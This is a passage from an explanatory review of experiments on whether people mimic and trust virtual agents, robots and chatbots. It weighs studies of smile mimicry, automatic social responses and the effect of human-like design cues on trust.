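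*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes another revision, in which people who deal with machines often enough develop separate habits for them. They would still respond without much thought, but they would be relying on their experience with machines and no longer applying the rules for people. Under this account, an automatic response to an agent would not be enough to support Reeves and Nass's idea that the brain mistakes the agent for a person.

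### What would make a response automatic?

In the 2008 chapter, Krämer cites four features by which the psychologist John Bargh defined automatic processes in 1994. A smile returned to an agent could have some of them and lack others, and each needs its own test:

- Unaware: people do not notice the process. Researchers could ask participants afterwards whether the agent had smiled and whether they had smiled back.
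- Efficient: it takes little mental effort. People should return the smile just as often while they are keeping a long number in mind.
- Uncontrollable: people cannot stop it. Participants whom the experimenter asks to keep a straight face should still show traces of a smile.
- Unintentional: it happens without a decision to do it. A courteous person who means to be friendly fails this condition, however quick the smile.

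The 2010 and 2012 experiments measured none of these. They tested whether responses depend on what people believe about their partner, which is a separate question. The 2013 experiment measured how long people smiled, from which we cannot tell whether they noticed the smile, intended it or could have suppressed it.

Beliefs can affect even automatic responses. *Social Agency as a continuum* reviews experiments on reflexive shifts of attention, which happen too fast for deliberation. The shifts depended on whether people thought a human was involved, not on whether the cue looked human.

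People can deliberately ignore whether they think a human or a program is asking. A participant who has agreed to answer personal questions for $20 may answer fully either way. In both experiments a camera under the screen also filmed the session, so even participants who thought they were talking to a program had reason to expect that a researcher would hear their answers, and may have been speaking partly to that researcher.

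The Threshold Model allows for automatic responses. Appel and colleagues give the example of a virtual character firing a loud gun, which frightens people whether or not they think a person controls the character. Belief should matter more for considered reactions, such as how much weight people give to praise. If returning a smile is automatic, then finding that people return an agent's smile as readily as an avatar's would not refute Blascovich.

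Appel and colleagues argue that their interview was still a fair test, because telling someone about the biggest disappointment of one's life is personal and deliberate, and believing that a human was behind the character made no difference to this disclosure. This is the stronger part of their argument, and Zhou and colleagues' self-disclosure result supports it. The finding counts against the Threshold Model for this kind of response, but it does not support the claim that people respond automatically, because deciding how much to reveal is far from automatic.

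## How have other researchers used and tested the findings?

Krämer and the agent builders she worked with still present at the same annual conference, Intelligent Virtual Agents (IVA), which covers the design, use and evaluation of characters that can interact socially. The *Detailed Program* for IVA (2025) lists a talk on human-like chatbots by Krämer and two colleagues, a paper co-written by Kopp on controlling an agent's body in real time, and one co-written by Gratch on whether language models can generate behaviour that suits an agent's personality.

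The programme shows that reviewers accepted this work, but not how much other researchers rely on it. Citations are only a rough guide, because many just mention a finding in passing. For example, in *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, Oh, Bailenson and colleagues (2016) mention the 2013 smile experiment as one of several with conflicting results. They make more use of the 2010 experiment with the Rapport Agent, in which people felt more mutual awareness with a character that nodded. They cite it as evidence that realistic behaviour helps, and so designed one of their groups to show what happens when avatars can only open and close their mouths. Krämer is one of the paper's four authors, so this is not independent use of the findings.

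Fasya, van den Bos and colleagues (2023) went further in *Smile mimicry smoothens human-virtual human interactions*, testing whether people mimic an agent's smile. Both papers report laboratory experiments, so neither shows that Krämer's findings have changed the agents people use outside the laboratory.

### Do people smile just after the agent does?

According to Fasya and colleagues, people in the 2013 experiment smiled longer with a smiling agent, but not more often. If they had been copying each smile, they should also have smiled more often. They may instead have held smiles they would have shown anyway. Krämer's group did not consider when the smiles occurred, so the experiment cannot show whether people were copying the agent.

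Fasya and colleagues had 65 students at Leiden University watch ten virtual agents on a monitor. Each agent told a story lasting just over two minutes about everyday events such as playing volleyball. Ten times per story, the agent smiled, moved its head, widened its pupils or blushed for four seconds, regardless of what it was saying, and then kept a neutral face for nine seconds. A student who did not know the hypotheses noted when participants smiled in the webcam recordings. A smile counted as a response if it began within eight seconds of the start of the agent's expression.

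Participants smiled after 62 of the agents' 1,523 smiles (4.1 per cent) and after 123 of the 4,567 other expressions (2.7 per cent). The difference was significant (p = .005), so the agents' smiles prompted some smiles in return.

But participants rarely smiled back. They smiled 62 times after the agents' smiles. They would have done so about 41 times if they had smiled only as often as after the other expressions, so the agents' smiles produced only about 21 extra smiles among 61 people. Participants were listening to a story and could not reply, so people may return smiles more readily in a conversation like the one in 2013. The count is uncertain because two further coders agreed only moderately with the first about when participants had smiled (kappa between 0.53 and 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement).

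The same people saw smiles and other movements, so the experiment also helps to show whether smiles are special. Participants did not significantly copy the agents' head movements (p = .207), pupil changes or blushes. This fits the idea that people reply to a smile but do not copy everything they see. However, participants moved their heads in only 114 of 5,790 cases, so the experiment could easily have missed some copying.

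### Does smiling back go with liking the agent?

After each story, participants rated the agent on a seven-point scale and decided how much of 6 euros to invest in it. They rated the agent higher when they had returned a smile than when they had not (5.65 vs. 5.15, p < .001). They also invested more (3.44 vs. 2.85 euros, p = .002).

Fasya and colleagues conclude that smile mimicry benefits the interaction. But participants were free to smile back or not, so those who did may have already liked the agent. In 2008, Likowski and colleagues found that people mimicked a virtual character's smiles more often when the experimenters had introduced it as kind rather than malicious. An appealing voice or story could also have made people both smile more and give better ratings. Fasya's team had checked that none of the stories provoked strong reactions, but participants could still have mildly preferred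 some of them.

The investments are even harder to interpret because participants were told that each virtual agent represented a real person who had already decided how much money to return. Participants may therefore have been trusting that person as much as the animated figure.

These results do not contradict the 2013 finding that an agent's smiles had no distinct effect on how people rated it. Krämer's group compared smiling agents with one that never smiled. In the Leiden experiment, all the agents smiled, and the researchers compared times when people smiled back with times when they did not.

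A rough calculation shows how both results could hold. If returning a smile raised a person's rating of the agent by half a point, the agents' smiles in Leiden would still have raised the average rating by less than 0.02 points, because they produced so few extra smiles. The effect may have been larger in 2013, when people were talking with the agent, but an agent can evidently get some smiles in return without becoming noticeably more popular.

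### Do people respond to the smile or to what it means?

In a friendly conversation, people will smile back whether they are copying a smile or reacting to its meaning. Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2018), in *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, used a game to separate the two responses. In San Diego, 27 students each played 32 dice games with an android, a robot with a lifelike face modeled on Albert Einstein's. The android was the student's teammate in some games, so they won or lost together, and an opponent in others, so its win was the student's loss.

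In half the games, students learned the result only from the android, which smiled when it won and frowned when it lost. In the other half, they read the result on a screen. Electrodes on the cheek and brow recorded activity in the muscles people use to smile and frown.

Students' expressions matched the android's when it was a teammate but not when it was an opponent. They smiled more when they won than when they lost (p = .02 in the last three seconds of recording), even if they learned of their win from an opponent's frown. Their facial reactions to the result did not differ significantly between playing with the android and playing against it (p = .46 for the cheek and .24 for the brow). They also smiled about as much when they read the result on the screen as when they learned it from the android, so winning evidently caused much of the smiling.

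The students may still have copied the android a little. If so, their reactions should have been stronger when it was a teammate, because copying and pleasure at winning would then have had the same effect on the face. But with only 27 people, the experiment could have missed such a difference.

The game also gave the expressions an unusually clear meaning. The researchers told students that the android's expressions were honest, and students had to read them to find out who had won. In an earlier experiment by Hofree and colleagues, people who simply watched the same android smiled when it smiled and frowned when it looked angry. A smile during small talk falls between these two situations, because it signals friendliness but the other person has nothing to win or lose by it.

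The task also mattered in an experiment by Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021), reported in *Does the Goal Matter?* They showed 45 people expressions of happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, fear and disgust on a physical robot, a filmed robot, a virtual agent and a filmed human. Participants first watched each expression and chose the matching emotion from a list. In a later round, they copied the expressions as closely as they could. Software measured their facial movements from video.

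The agent that participants found most likeable, most human-like and least uncanny received the least spontaneous mimicry, though it should have received the most if people mimic those they like. Perugia and colleagues suggest that a likeable agent becomes a distraction when the goal is to recognise emotions.

Another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation. Participants spontaneously mimicked expressions when they were less certain which emotion they had seen. People may copy a face partly to help themselves read it, and have less need to when the expression is clear. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known, and neither applies easily to small talk, where nobody has to name the other person's emotion.

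Earlier research that Perugia and colleagues review also suggests that people mimic virtual agents and robots less strongly than they mimic humans. Zhou and colleagues found no such difference in social alignment, but their measure also includes alignment in words, so there could still be a difference in facial mimicry.

### Was the animation too crude?

People who smile are usually rated better, but Oh and colleagues point out that experiments with virtual characters have given more mixed results. Cafaro and colleagues found that people judged an agent more positively when it smiled as they walked up to it in virtual reality. Verhagen and colleagues used still pictures of an agent and found no difference. Oh and colleagues suggest that technical limits, such as smiles that were static or appeared abruptly, made the characters less realistic and may have weakened the effect.

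This is plausible for still pictures but less convincing for the 2013 experiment, where the agent's smile was realistic enough for people to smile longer in response. They could still have found it insincere, but Krumhuber and colleagues found that even people whose smiles seem false are rated better than people with neutral faces.

Oh and colleagues describe another experiment that is stronger evidence against the explanation. An experimenter pressed a button to make a character smile. The smile improved ratings when participants thought the character was an agent, but lowered them when participants thought a real person was communicating through it. The researchers suggested that people expect more realistic behaviour from a human, which may explain the lower ratings. But the same crude animation improved the agent's ratings, so crudeness alone does not prevent an agent from benefiting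 from a smile.

For their own experiment, Oh and colleagues tracked real smiles and reproduced them on avatars. The 158 participants talked in pairs, seeing only each other's avatars. Each pair played a guessing game and then had ten minutes to get to know each other. For some pairs, the software made every smile 50 per cent stronger. A pilot study had shown that people hardly noticed an increase of 20 per cent. Other pairs saw each other's smiles at their actual strength or saw only mouths opening and closing.

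Pairs whose avatars smiled more strongly used more positive words to describe the experience than pairs whose avatars smiled at normal strength. This shows that changing an avatar's smile can affect what people report as well as how much they smile. But both groups saw equally realistic animation and everyone was talking to a real person, so the comparison cannot show whether better animation would have improved the 2013 agent's ratings.

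A direct test would show two groups an agent that smiles at the same moments, with stiff animation for one group and lifelike animation for the other. Until someone runs that test, an effect too small for the 2013 experiment to detect explains the result at least as well as crude animation does.

### What happens when the agent copies the person?

Other researchers have tested whether people prefer an agent that mimics them, rather than whether people mimic the agent. Bailenson and Yee reported in 2005 that people found a virtual character more likeable and persuasive when it copied their head movements. According to Fasya and colleagues, two later teams found no significant effect on how trustworthy such a character seemed. Bailenson and colleagues found in 2008 that people trusted a character less if they noticed it copying them.

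In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested mimicry with an agent that can hold an open conversation. Twenty people in virtual reality each spoke four times with an AI counsellor whose replies came from a language model. In one conversation, the counsellor copied the person's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching after about two to four seconds. In another, it acknowledged the person's feelings and referred to details of what they had said. It did both in a third conversation and neither in a fourth.

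The counsellor's words had a clearer effect than its movements. Attentive wording made it seem more empathetic (p = .013, partial eta squared .281), while mimicry had no significant effect on empathy (p = .273). Mimicry's effect on how human the counsellor seemed fell just short of significance (p = .052), but the size of that effect is very uncertain with a sample of twenty.

Gomez and colleagues also found that the eight women in the study rated the counsellor more favourably the longer it had copied them. But the copying may not have caused the better ratings. The counsellor could only copy expressions the women showed, so those who enjoyed the conversation and smiled more would also have been copied more. The analysis also treated all sixteen conversations, two per woman, as separate cases, which can make a relationship look more certain than it is.

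A further difficulty is that the counsellor that copies people also smiles and moves more than the one that does not. To separate the effect of copying from that of liveliness, researchers would need another counsellor that makes the same movements at times unrelated to what the person does.

### Do human-like cues make people trust a chatbot?

Krämer has recently studied chatbots, which usually communicate in text and have no face or body. Her talk at IVA 2025 became the paper *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann, 2025), whose subtitle refers to human-like design cues that do not foster trust. IVA's programme had listed the talk as "My AI is My (Virtual) Friend", without the "not".

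In another of her chatbot studies, *Tricking into Trusting?*, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) were concerned that social cues may make people trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In an experiment with 617 people, they varied two cues in ChatGPT, typing behaviour and addressing users personally. If such cues do not increase trust, designers can make a chatbot friendlier with less risk that people will believe its mistakes.

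The finding in the IVA paper's title is also evidence against the broadest version of the revised Ethopoeia concept, because adding a human-like cue does not always strengthen people's response, at least for trust.

This has only limited bearing on animated agents. Trust in a chatbot may depend mainly on whether its answers seem correct, while an agent making small talk makes few factual claims. A text chatbot also can't smile at people and have them smile back, so studying one can't show whether a face changes what they do. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot, with an animated face for only one group, and recording both how much people trust it and how they behave.
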